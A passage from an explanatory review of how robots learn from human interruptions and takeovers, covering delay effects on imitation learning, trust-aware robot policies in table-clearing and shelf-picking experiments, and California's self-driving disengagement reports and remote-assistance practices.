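People need time to notice a mistake and act on it. Liu and colleagues measured an average delay of about two seconds, during which their robot arm took roughly 15 actions. MILE would treat the mistake and most of the actions during the delay as steps without an interruption, and therefore as evidence of acceptable behaviour. It would count the interruption against whatever the operator expected the robot to do about two seconds after the mistake, which might have been a sensible attempt to recover.

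Delay causes a different problem for imitation. If the operator grabs the wheel just before the vehicle hits a tree, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not how to stay on the road. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where operators can't recognise danger and react quickly. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured the effect by training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from a scripted operator controlling a simulated humanoid. Average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones.

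Discarding a fixed stretch of data before each interruption, as Sirius does, works best when the delay between the bad action and the interruption is consistent. Reinforcement learning is more flexible, because the robot learns that an early action tends to lead to a later penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 15 steps away still counts for 86 per cent of its value, but the robot needs enough experience to learn which of those 15 actions mattered. Annotators can also mark when the trouble really began, as they did for the off-road robot's alarm, but this takes extra work.

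After each interruption, Zhu and colleagues ask the operator for a rough label from 1 (a minor mistake caught early) to 4 (an interruption too late to prevent a crash). They assume that the operator interrupts when the errors over a recent stretch add up to more than the operator's current tolerance, which the label measures. A stretch that provoked an interruption at tolerance 3 must then have been worse than one that passed without an interruption at tolerance 3 or below. From many such comparisons, the robot learns to estimate how bad each action is and adjusts its policy to avoid the worst ones.

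In simulated motorway driving, 34 per cent of drives with this method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. Some of the improvement came from additional unsupervised drives; without them, the figure was 50 per cent. It was 58 per cent when the labels came from the planned tolerance instead of the operator's report. The gain was much smaller for a left turn across traffic, where the figures were 40 and 45 per cent. All the driving tests used a simple two-dimensional simulator, and the motorway task needed more than 2,200 interruptions.

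### Silence from an operator who isn't watching

If an operator is not always watching, silence is weaker evidence, but an interruption is as informative as before. Suppose the operator in the cone example watches half the time. The probability of an interruption falls from 0.62 to 0.31 if driving on is worse, and from 0.08 to 0.04 if it is not, so the ratio is still about eight to one. Silence lowers the probability that driving on is worse from 0.5 to 0.42, compared with 0.29 when the operator is always watching.

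The error grows with repetition. Suppose the vehicle drives past the same kind of object five times without an interruption. If it assumes the operator is always watching, it will estimate a probability of about 1 per cent that driving on is worse. If there is an even chance that the operator wasn't watching during any of the five passes, the correct probability is 38 per cent.

Zhu and colleagues saw this kind of failure in their driving tests with an earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, which penalises situations just before an interruption and rewards those without one. Every motorway drive with that method ended in a crash or off the road. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to delayed interruptions, which made dangerous driving look acceptable. Their human operators sometimes failed to react in time or waited to see whether the vehicle would recover by itself.

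Their own method compares silent stretches only with interrupted ones at the same or a higher tolerance, so silence from a distracted operator counts for less. But this requires knowing how tolerant the operator was during the silence. Ignoring silence, as HG-DAgger does, avoids the problem but discards the information that MILE is designed to use. A more direct solution would be to include in the model the probability that the operator is watching, as in the Mars rover example, and estimate it from eye tracking or another independent signal.

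### Wrong expectations of the robot

An operator may also stop a robot that was about to do the right thing. If the vehicle is certain to steer round the cone and the operator knows this, the probability of an interruption is 0.02. If the operator instead believes there is a 0.8 probability that it will drive on, the probability of an interruption rises to 0.62, and almost all of those interruptions are needless.

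The damage from an unnecessary interruption depends on the learning method. In HG-DAgger and MILE, the operator's correction agrees with the robot's plan, so the policy changes little. RLIF gives a reward of −1 to whatever the robot did just before the interruption, even if it was the best available action, and repeated penalties could teach the robot to abandon it. An operator who expects too much of the robot will make the opposite mistake and let it continue into trouble, which makes the absence of an interruption misleading.

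MILE's second network could in principle learn that an operator has the wrong expectations. However, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that expectations are accurate and leave the effect of wrong ones to future work. In their human study, they also showed participants the updated policy after each round, which would help keep expectations current. Some other methods show the operator every proposed action before the robot carries it out, but this would be too slow for most arm movements.

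### Single actions or lack of progress

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested whether people interrupt because of bad actions. Eight people supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a separate, highly skilled policy for each task and used it to estimate how good each situation and action was.

The robot's actions were almost equally good, relative to the best available, whether or not the operator was interrupting. Progress over the preceding steps distinguished the two cases much better. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore propose a model with two interruption rates, a high one when

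V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

and a low one otherwise. V is the value of a situation, k is the number of steps the operator looks back, and δ is the least progress the operator accepts. This resembles the lateness trigger of the 2014 scripted operator, except that it can act long before a deadline.

| Model of interruption | Predicted interruptions that were real | Real interruptions it predicted |
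|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| Bad single action | 11% | 45% |
| Lack of progress | 18% | 61% |

The progress model was the best of the three, but more than four in five of the interruptions it predicted did not happen. Participants had been told when to intervene, which would explain part of the result if the instructions mentioned insufficient progress. The comparison used a rule similar to RLIF's for bad actions and did not test MILE's probit model. In the arm tasks, MILE gives its networks the three previous steps as well as the current one, but Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that it doesn't represent an operator who waits to see whether the robot recovers.

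The corrections were also often poor. Depending on the participant and task, the operator's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of cases. About 30 per cent of takeovers left the robot further from its goal. These figures may somewhat understate the quality of the corrections, because the skilled policy used to judge them could undervalue a different but workable approach, such as grasping an object from the other side. Even so, a robot that copies every correction will copy many mistakes. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, likewise treats corrections as a mixture of good and bad examples.

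Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the choice of scripted operator changed which learning method performed best. The progress model ranked six methods in the same order as four human operators did, while the bad-action rule favoured HG-DAgger. This is another reason to give MILE's real-arm test more weight than its simulations.

### Real robots in 2025 and 2026

Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, gives a small bonus to the operator's corrections so that the robot tries similar actions. It keeps a separate estimate of the true task reward, because otherwise the bonus would spread back to the mistakes that led to the interruption and make them look desirable. The robot can still drop a correction that doesn't help.

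In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with Q-OIL, and in none with a method that combined imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning. The operator was in control for 18 per cent of training steps with Q-OIL and 25 per cent with the other method. When the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, it succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts with Q-OIL and 30 per cent with the other method, but each method had only ten attempts.

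Other recent work also reports fewer interruptions. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested a robot arm on five tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard. Its method raised average success by 8.6 per cent and cut interruptions by 57 per cent compared with HIL-SERL, which adds corrections to a reinforcement learner's data. In *ARMADA* (2025), the interruption rate fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of further training, compared with 8.8 points for Sirius. But ARMADA started with a higher interruption rate than Sirius, so it had more room to improve.

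A fall in interruptions doesn't by itself show which part of a method caused it. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) tracked five tasks for dexterous robot hands, and the share of steps under the operator's control fell almost to zero both with and without its proposed predictive model. An operator who gradually stopped paying attention would produce the same decline, so the robot's success rate when working alone is the better test of what it has learned.

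## Experiments with people: when they interrupt and what it does to trust

A robot can infer trust from interruptions only if the two are correlated. Experimenters can check this by recording what operators do and asking them how much they trust the robot. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University did this in 2012 with a real robot, whose operators could take back part of the driving at any time.

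### Warnings and control switches

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants took a robot through a slalom course. They could let the robot drive itself or switch to a shared mode and do some of the driving. They also had a second task, and the workload was high enough that they needed the autonomous mode to finish in time. The robot became less reliable for part of the run, either early, in the middle or late. After each wrong turn, participants heard how many wrong turns the robot had made and what the penalty was.

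In *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues searched the same data for signs of lost trust that a robot could detect by itself. They counted the warnings a participant had heard since the last switch and measured the time between the latest warning and the next switch. These warnings went to the operator, so they record the robot's errors, unlike warnings that an operator gives to signal displeasure.

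Among participants who switched after a warning, those who had received more warnings reported lower trust at the end of the run. The correlation was −0.40, so the number of warnings accounts for about 16 per cent of the variation in reported trust. But participants with more warnings also tended to spend more time in autonomous mode, with a correlation of 0.42.

Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people facing repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the easier way to drive. The measure may also contribute, because the count resets to zero at every switch. Somebody who stays in autonomous mode through five errors will therefore have both a high count and a lot of autonomous driving.

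In the three conditions with a drop in reliability, participants switched modes 400 times, and only 39 of those switches followed a warning. The total includes switches back into autonomous mode, which are not interruptions, so the share for interruptions alone may differ. Even so, a robot that attributed every mode switch to its latest wrong turn would usually be wrong.

Participants switched most often when reliability dropped in the middle of the run (181 times, compared with 125 for an early drop and 94 for a late one). It is less clear how quickly they reacted. Kaniarasu and colleagues found the longest gaps between warning and switch when the drop came early, and concluded that people were slower to recognise it. But they also report that the fuller analysis by Desai and colleagues showed people taking twice as long to leave autonomous mode after a drop in the middle as after an early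 one.

A rating at the end of a run can't show when trust fell. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) therefore studied trust during the run. According to a summary by Chen and colleagues, failures lowered trust, and early failures lowered it much more than later ones. A robot that counts all failures equally will miss this difference. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) proposed measures of how closely trust follows performance from moment to moment.

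In the 2012 regression analysis, participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Operators trusted the robot more when they were less aware of the situation, according to the project report on Grantome, a database of research grants. Feedback about the robot's status could also raise trust, but it added to operators' workload.

### Clearing the table

Chen and colleagues compared their trust-POMDP robot, which leaves the wine glass until last, with the robot that ignores trust and takes the glass first. They ran one experiment online, with 201 people who watched videos and chose at each step whether to intervene, and another with 20 people and a real robot arm. Each participant worked with only one of the two robots. Neither robot ever failed, and neither had access to participants' trust ratings.

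| Reduction in interruption rate with the trust-aware robot | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 201 people | 54% | 31% |
| Real robot, 20 people | 100% | 71% |

The trust-aware robot also earned significantly more points in both experiments. But the large percentages for the real robot come from very few decisions. Each group had ten people and each person saw one glass, so a reduction of 71 per cent must be a fall from seven interruptions to two. According to Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

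Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two groups. People interrupted the trust-aware robot less because it had already moved four objects by the time it reached for the glass. The other robot reached for the glass at the start, before people had seen what it could do, but those who let it take the glass gained a lot of trust from that early success.

The experiments therefore give more direct evidence for the benefit of handling the objects in this order than for the benefit of estimating trust. A robot that always started with the bottles would probably have done about as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

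### Collecting objects from shelves

Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, added the option for the robot to ask for help. Their simulated robot, an arm on a mobile base, collected objects from grocery shelves while the operator watched through several camera views. For each object, the robot either tried by itself or asked for help, and when it asked, the operator steered the arm with a joystick. The operator could also interrupt before an attempt and collect the object by hand.

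An object was hard if an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path to it, and easy otherwise. The robot succeeded with 97 per cent of easy objects and 75 per cent of hard ones. The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded and lost 4 when it failed. The team earned 1 point for a requested takeover and nothing for an interruption.

The researchers recruited 39 students and excluded six, for reasons such as constantly checking their phones. The other 33 each supervised 71 attempts, 30 of them with hard objects. The robot asked for help at random, with 10 per cent of easy objects and 33 per cent of hard ones, so that the data would cover many situations.

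Participants interrupted 18 per cent of the robot's attempts at hard objects and 0.6 per cent of its attempts at easy ones. To maximise their expected score, they should have let the robot try every time, because an uninterrupted attempt at a hard object earned 3 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = 1.25 points on average and an interruption earned 0. Unless participants could tell beforehand which attempts would fail, their interruptions were a sign of under-trust.

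Mangalindan and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model in which trust is either high or low and the operator's actions depend on it. They chose the probabilities that best fit the recorded sequences of actions, without using trust ratings. For hard objects, the estimated probability that the operator relied on the robot was 0.94 under high trust and 0.43 under low trust. For easy objects, the probabilities were 1 and 0.97.

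### What one interruption does to the belief

These probabilities can replace the invented ones in the earlier examples. Suppose the robot's belief in high trust is 0.7 when it tries to collect a hard object and the operator interrupts. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is

0.7 × 0.06 / (0.7 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.57) = 0.20

The table repeats the calculation for the other possible events, leaving out any change in trust that the event itself causes.

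| Event | Probability under high trust | Probability under low trust | Belief in high trust, starting from 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard object, interruption | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Hard object, no interruption | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Easy object, no interruption | 1 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Takeover that the robot requested | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Nearly everyone lets the robot take an easy object, so researchers can infer almost nothing about trust from that choice. They can infer nothing about trust from requested takeovers, because participants complied regardless of how much they trusted the robot.

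The estimate of 0.43 has a standard error of 0.15. If the true value is between 0.28 and 0.58, an interruption on a hard object lowers the belief to between 0.16 and 0.25, and the absence of an interruption raises it to between 0.79 and 0.89. The conclusion therefore holds across this range.

The estimated probability of an interruption on an easy object under high trust is zero, so a single accidental interruption would lower the belief that trust is high from 0.70 to zero.

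The update that Mangalindan and colleagues give for their own robot labels an interruption as a faulty outcome, just like a failure, and applies the change in trust that usually follows such an outcome. It accounts for the interruption lowering trust, but doesn't use the interruption as evidence of how much the operator trusted the robot beforehand. For a hard object, high trust stays high with probability 0.67 and low trust becomes high with probability 0.12, so a 0.70 belief that trust is high falls only to 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.51.

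### How trust changes from one object to the next

The same researchers, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, also fitted the model to nine participants in a smaller experiment, reported in *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2023), which allows a check on the 2024 results. The probabilities of reliance were almost the same as in 2024, at 0.95 and 0.46 for hard objects and 1 and 0.98 for easy ones, but the probabilities that trust would change were often very different.

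| Change in trust | 2023 (9 people) | 2024 (33 people) | Standard error, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to high, after success with a hard object | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Low to high, after success with an easy object | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| High to low, after a faulty outcome with a hard object | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| High to low, after a faulty outcome with an easy object | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Low to high, after an assistance request for a hard object | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

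Some of the differences may come from the robots, since the 2023 robot succeeded with 83 per cent of hard objects and the team lost only 3 points for a failure. Nine people are also too few to estimate so many probabilities well. A designer could use the reliance figures from either experiment with some confidence, but not the figures for how trust changes.

The category of faulty outcomes also combines interruptions with robot failures. In the 2024 data, participants interrupted 18 per cent of attempts at hard objects, and the robot failed in about 20 per cent (a quarter of the uninterrupted attempts). Nearly half of the faulty outcomes with hard objects were therefore interruptions, so the 0.33 in the table doesn't measure the effect of failure alone.

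In both experiments, success with an easy object did nothing to restore low trust, which is a problem for the trust-POMDP's strategy of starting with bottles. A possible explanation is that easy successes raise the trust people report without making them more willing to let the robot try something hard. The experiment with a second task, described below, supports the first half of this explanation, because reported trust rose about as much after easy successes as after hard ones.

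The researchers highlight their estimate that a robot can raise trust by asking for help with a hard object, perhaps because it seems cautious. In the 2024 fit, however, the estimated probability is smaller than its standard error, so the data are compatible with no effect.

### When the robot should ask for help

Mangalindan and colleagues used the 2024 model to calculate the best policy for the robot. Under this policy, the robot never asks for help with an easy object, and it asks for help with a hard one unless its estimated probability that trust is high is above about 0.73.

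A calculation that considers only the next object gives nearly the same threshold. Asking earns 1 point. Trying earns 1.25 if the operator lets the robot continue, so trying is better when the probability of that exceeds 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the robot believes with probability b that trust is high, the probability that the operator lets it continue is 0.94b + 0.43(1 − b), which passes 0.8 when b is about 0.73. Planning further ahead therefore hardly changes this policy, even though the long-term effect on trust is the main reason for using a POMDP.

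Recovery from an interruption depends on the uncertain figure of 0.13. Under the printed update, one interruption on a hard object lowers the robot's belief from 0.82, the fitted initial value, to 0.57. Easy successes don't raise the belief, so only assistance requests can. The robot has to ask for help with four hard objects before it tries one alone again. If requests had no effect on trust, it would ask for help with every hard object from then on, however patient the operator had become.

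To test the policy, the researchers recruited 20 new participants and used data from 18. Each supervised 40 attempts with the trust-aware robot and 40 with one that ignored trust and never asked for help, in random order. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Average trust on a questionnaire was 44.0 before the experiment, 44.9 after the robot that ignored trust and 50.7 after the trust-aware one. The difference between the last two is significant (p = 0.034), but would not be after a strict correction for the three comparisons.

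The fitted model predicts a gain of less than 4 points, much smaller than the 15 observed. Under the model, 20 easy objects should earn about 56 points whichever robot collects them. Twenty hard objects should earn about 20 points if the robot always tries, and at most 23.5 with the trust-aware policy, even if trust is always high. Chance may have contributed to the larger gain, since one success in place of one failure adds 7 points. The robot that never asked for help may also have annoyed people more than the model allows for.

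The comparison robot ignored trust and always tried hard objects rather than asking, because trying had a slightly higher expected value (1.02 points against 1). In the 2023 experiment, the same kind of calculation favoured always asking. The trust-aware robot did better in that experiment too, with a median of 57 points against 51, but only five people took part.

### A second task that competes for attention

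Operators outside the laboratory often have other work to do. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), eleven students followed a ball with the mouse on one screen while they supervised the robot on another. Each student made 60 attempts and rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each object.

Participants interrupted at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in the 2023 experiment, which had no second task. The robot was less reliable with hard objects this time (75 per cent against 83), which should have led to more interruptions. Participants probably interrupted less because they were busy, although the two experiments used different groups of people. A robot that inferred higher trust from the lower interruption rate would have been wrong.

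Mangalindan and Srivastava model the probability of reliance on a hard object as

P(no interruption) = S(0.20T + 0.40G − 2.7)

where S is the logistic function used earlier, T is trust and G is engagement in the tracking task. Engagement also runs from 0 to 10 and is close to a tenth of the tracking score in per cent. With the typical tracking scores of 82 to 89 per cent, it would be about 8.5. The formula gives the following chances of an interruption on a hard object:

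| | Engagement 8.5 | Engagement 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust 7 | 11% | 33% |
| Trust 3 | 21% | 52% |

A fall in engagement from 8.5 to 5 raises the chance of an interruption more than a fall in trust from 7 to 3 does. For easy objects, the chance stays between 0.7 and 1.4 per cent in all four cases.

However, engagement may not measure workload alone. The model uses engagement from the previous attempt, and tracking scores were below 75 per cent whenever participants interrupted. Low engagement can therefore indicate that the operator interrupted the previous attempt, and someone who interrupts often is likely to do so again.

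The robot always tried easy objects. With hard ones, it asked for help whenever engagement was below 5, and otherwise only when trust was low. During the test, it estimated trust from interruptions and tracking scores, without any ratings. Five people each worked with this robot and with one that never asked for help. The median total score was 65.75 with the first robot and 57 with the second, and participants interrupted the first 16 times in total and the second 23 times.

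Part of this decrease is automatic, because an operator can't interrupt an attempt that the robot has already handed over. A requested takeover is still work for a busy operator, but the robot stops and waits, so the operator can finish tracking the ball before picking up the joystick.

### Lower trust after an interruption

In the experiment with the second task, participants reported the least trust after interrupting. Their ratings averaged 7.37 after a success, 7.03 after an assistance request, 6.60 after a failure and 6.17 after an interruption. These averages can't show that interrupting lowers trust. Whether an attempt would succeed was decided at random, but participants chose when to interrupt, and they probably did so when their trust was already low.

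The fitted model tries to separate the two by taking earlier trust into account:

new trust = 0.92 × old trust + effect of the event

A success had an effect of 0.76 with an easy object and 0.78 with a hard one. The corresponding effects were −0.38 and −0.43 for a failure, and 0.26 and 0.52 for an assistance request. An interruption had an effect of −0.12.

The factor of 0.92 lowers trust at every step, so a positive effect doesn't always raise trust. If the old trust is 7, a success with a hard object raises it to about 7.2, a failure lowers it to 6.0, and an interruption lowers it to 6.3. The drop is smaller after an interruption than after a failure, even though the average rating was lower after interruptions. This fits the idea that many interruptions came from people whose trust had already fallen.

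An assistance request for a hard object lowers a trust of 7 only slightly, to 6.96. It raises trust only if trust is below 0.52/0.08 = 6.5, or below 3.25 for an easy object. The claim that asking for help increases trust is therefore true in this model only for operators whose trust is fairly low. For other operators, a request leaves trust higher than a failure would but lower than a success would.

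As in the table-clearing task, an operator who steps in never finds out whether the robot would have succeeded. Low trust can then persist, because the operator interrupts attempts that could have changed their mind. Researchers could test cause and effect more rigorously by having people step in at randomly chosen moments and comparing their ratings with those of people who let the same attempts continue.

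### Lateness, failure and danger

Lateness is the scripted operator's first trigger, but none of the experiments above varied how late the robot was. The best evidence for this trigger comes from the earlier studies of the tunnel robot and the robot arm, in which people reacted to a lack of progress. Those results do not establish how much trust people lose in a robot when it is late.

The evidence for an effect of failure is stronger. Desai and colleagues varied when the robot became unreliable, and the drops in reliability changed both reported trust and switching. Mangalindan and colleagues made failures random, which allows a fair comparison with successes. But their participants interrupted before an attempt, so a failure could affect only their decisions about later attempts, whereas the scripted operator interrupts the drive that has just failed.

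People in these experiments could also see or hear that something had gone wrong. On the slalom course, a voice announced every wrong turn. A vehicle that loses track of its position without warning gives its operator much less to react to, so operators may take longer to react to silent failures than they did in these studies.

Experiments on danger have mostly tested how people react when they expect a loss. The wine glass and the blocked shelf made people interrupt more, but the worst possible result was a loss of points. Morales, Carter and colleagues, in *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots*, point out that researchers know little about how people react to robots that actually damage property or injure people. No comparable measurement supports the scripted operator's 95 per cent chance of stopping after a collision.

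Real robots also fail more than once. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) studies how people perceive a robot that fails repeatedly, and whether it matters that the robot is aware of its failures. An experiment on interruptions could use the same design to test whether a third failure makes an operator step in sooner than the first does.

### How much trust explains

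Risk explains a large part of when people interrupt. In the 2024 shelf experiment, participants stopped hard attempts about 30 times as often as easy ones. They interrupted so rarely on easy objects that trust could make almost no difference to the rate.

For hard objects, the answer depends on how trust is defined. The hidden Markov model puts the chance of an interruption at 6 per cent under high trust and 57 per cent under low trust. But the model was fitted without trust ratings, and it separates high from low trust in whatever way best explains the interruptions. Some people also interrupt more than others. In 2023, Mangalindan and colleagues noticed that certain participants lost trust easily and often interrupted even on easy objects. Their model could not represent this because it treats everyone alike.

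They compared the hidden state with trust ratings that participants gave after each shelf. The median belief in high trust rose with the rating, and they conclude that the two are isomorphic, meaning they have the same structure. Their fitted curve supports a weaker claim, that the hidden state separates low ratings from middling ones but barely distinguishes middling from high. The curve rises from 0.46 at a rating of 3, the lowest anyone gave, to 0.81 at 5, then only to 0.88 at 7.

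Reported trust has a smaller effect on interruptions. In the model with the second task, an operator with an engagement of 8.5 interrupts 8 per cent of hard attempts at a trust rating of 9 and 21 per cent at a rating of 3. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.7 for the higher rating and 0.3 for the lower, an interruption reduces the probability of the higher rating to 0.45, compared with 0.20 for the hidden state. This is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues, whose decision model improved slightly when it included trust.

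A robot can therefore use an interruption on a hard task to predict whether the same operator will interrupt the next one. The interruption is much weaker evidence that the operator would report low trust. The prediction applies mainly to operators who are watching the robot, because the researchers excluded students who kept looking at their phones. Those students may have been the most realistic operators in the experiment, and the fact that they didn't interrupt would have looked like trust.

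## Field records: takeovers of deployed vehicles and robots

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving vehicles on its roads to report their disengagements, the occasions when a vehicle left autonomous mode. Each entry gives the date, the type of road, a short description of the cause, and whether the test driver, the vehicle, a remote operator or a passenger initiated it. A disengagement initiated by the test driver is a takeover, while one initiated by the vehicle is closer to an assistance request.

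### Who ends autonomous driving

People initiate most disengagements. *Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) analysed the early California reports. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), written for the US Department of Transportation, summarised that work and analysed reports from two later years.

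| Period | Disengagements analysed | Initiated by the human driver |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 to November 2018 | 5,731 | 75% |
| 2022 | 8,216 | 89% |
| 2023 | 6,562 | 84% |

The 75 per cent comes from a small part of the record. Companies reported 159,840 disengagements in the first period, about one every 23 miles. Boggs and colleagues left out about 147,000 of them because the two companies that reported them described every human-initiated disengagement only as "operator takeover". In 2022, Apple filed 73 per cent of all the reports, so that year's figure mostly reflects the habits of Apple's drivers.

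Companies also differ in what they report. Khan and colleagues note that Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, simulates what would have followed without the takeover and leaves out cases where nothing bad would have happened. This makes the latest figures hard to compare. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, uses state data to report that in 2025 Waymo's test vehicles averaged 19,234 miles per disengagement, Zoox's 60,682 and Nuro's 646. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

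That was probably the last full year of such data. Under new rules that took effect on 28 April 2026, a test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that the old reports included precautionary and routine takeovers and did not provide meaningful safety insights. The number of reported takeovers will probably fall even if vehicles and drivers behave as before.

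California's old rules for reporting takeovers exempted vehicles with deployment permits, which companies need for regular service. According to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), the new rules cover some deployed cars that drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. Manufacturers of these cars must report each takeover that follows a system failure, but not those prompted by impatience or unease.

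### Lateness, failure and danger

The scripted operator in the 2014 simulations interrupted a robot when it was late, failed or collided. Khan and colleagues instead sorted the 2022 and 2023 disengagements by the part of the driving task that had gone wrong. The reports do not record what triggered each disengagement, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| What went wrong | Share of known causes | Example | Likely trigger |
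|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% | Misjudging another road user's path | Danger |
| Planning | 21% | Failing to give way | Danger or lateness |
| System | 17% | Hardware or software fault | Failure |
| Perception | 17% | Misreading a traffic light | Danger or lateness |
| Control | 11% | Braking or steering fault | Danger or failure |
| Localisation | 9% | Mismatch with the map | Failure or danger |
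| Outside the system | 1% | Another driver's illegal manoeuvre | Danger |

The table has no category for takeovers caused by delay. If a driver takes over because the car has waited too long behind a parked van, the company might report a planning problem, or a perception problem if the car mistook the van for traffic. The table therefore can't show how often impatience leads to a takeover.

Danger is probably the most common reason for these takeovers, but very few can have followed a collision. Between 2014 and 2018, the vehicles had 124 crashes, fewer than one for every thousand disengagements. Test drivers mostly take over before the vehicle hits anything, whereas the scripted operator reacts only after a collision. A hazard rate fitted to these drivers' takeovers would have to rise as a collision becomes likely.

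Some reasons for takeovers fit none of the three triggers. Khan and colleagues list courtesy to other road users and the driver's own caution or preference. They also found two descriptions of drivers disengaging the system by mistake. Boggs and colleagues excluded takeovers that companies had planned in order to test new features, which would otherwise have looked like responses to poor driving by the system.

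Drivers who use partial automation in their own cars also take over for social reasons. Nordhoff's study of Tesla users, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, reports that the reactions of passengers and other road users can lead a driver to disengage. The driver may sense that the car's behaviour has caused discomfort, anger or embarrassment. For example, if the car hesitates at a junction and somebody behind sounds their horn, the driver may take over after two seconds, long before the delay would matter to them. A robot that logs only its own speed and position would not record this kind of cause.

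The wording of the California reports adds further uncertainty because companies reuse stock phrases. The 14,778 reports from 2022 and 2023 contain only 238 distinct descriptions for 2022 and 304 for 2023. The share of reports attributed to planning fell from 30 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. Khan and colleagues attribute such shifts partly to companies joining or leaving the programme and describing causes differently, so the fall is weak evidence that planning improved.

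### Help that the vehicle requests

A driverless robotaxi has nobody aboard to take over, but its company employs remote staff who can help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they provide this help. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks send a request when they meet something like an unusual road closure. A remote specialist then offers information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can do so safely. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway.

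The vehicle starts these exchanges, so they are not interruptions. They give the operator less control than the assistance requests in the shelf experiments, where the operator took the joystick. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Waymo state that their remote staff don't drive the vehicle.

Tesla gives remote staff more control. According to its letter, they can drive the vehicle as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles per hour and never exceeding 10. This is a takeover in the sense that a person drives, but staff cannot connect to vehicles at will, and the contact still begins with a call for help from the vehicle or a rider.

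Motional writes in its letter that a remote agent may direct the vehicle to move or stop in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene. This would be an interruption if the vehicle hadn't asked for help, but Motional gives no count of such cases.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their remote staff "intervene". That figure would mainly show how often the vehicles were uncertain, not how often people were dissatisfied with them. A vehicle that requests help at every traffic cone would have a high rate even if the staff thought its driving was excellent.

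Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. It attributes the drop to better lane changes and obstacle avoidance. These are shares of all interactions, so we can't tell from them whether the total number fell. Waymo reports that requests per mile have decreased but doesn't give a rate. It also says its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

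Waymo reports in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it has about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The agents don't monitor vehicles between requests, so their silence during a drive isn't evidence that they trust the vehicle.

Remote advice can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. All seven companies had given assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A vehicle that learns from remote staff's answers, as Motional says its vehicles may, needs a way to detect such mistakes before it copies them.

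### The same rate from two different fleets

Companies and their critics often treat fewer disengagements per mile as a sign of better driving. But the number of takeovers also depends on how many hazards the operator notices. Suppose two fleets each have nine interruptions per 1,000 km, all of them justified:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards per 1,000 km | 10 | 18 |
| Share the operators catch | 90% | 50% |
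| Interruptions per 1,000 km | 9 | 9 |
| Missed hazards per 1,000 km | 1 | 9 |

Fleet B produces nearly twice as many hazards, and nine times as many pass without an interruption. The interruption rate alone cannot distinguish the fleets. In general, if operators catch a share c of H hazards, there are H × c interruptions and H × (1 − c) missed hazards. The number of interruptions alone cannot determine both H and c.

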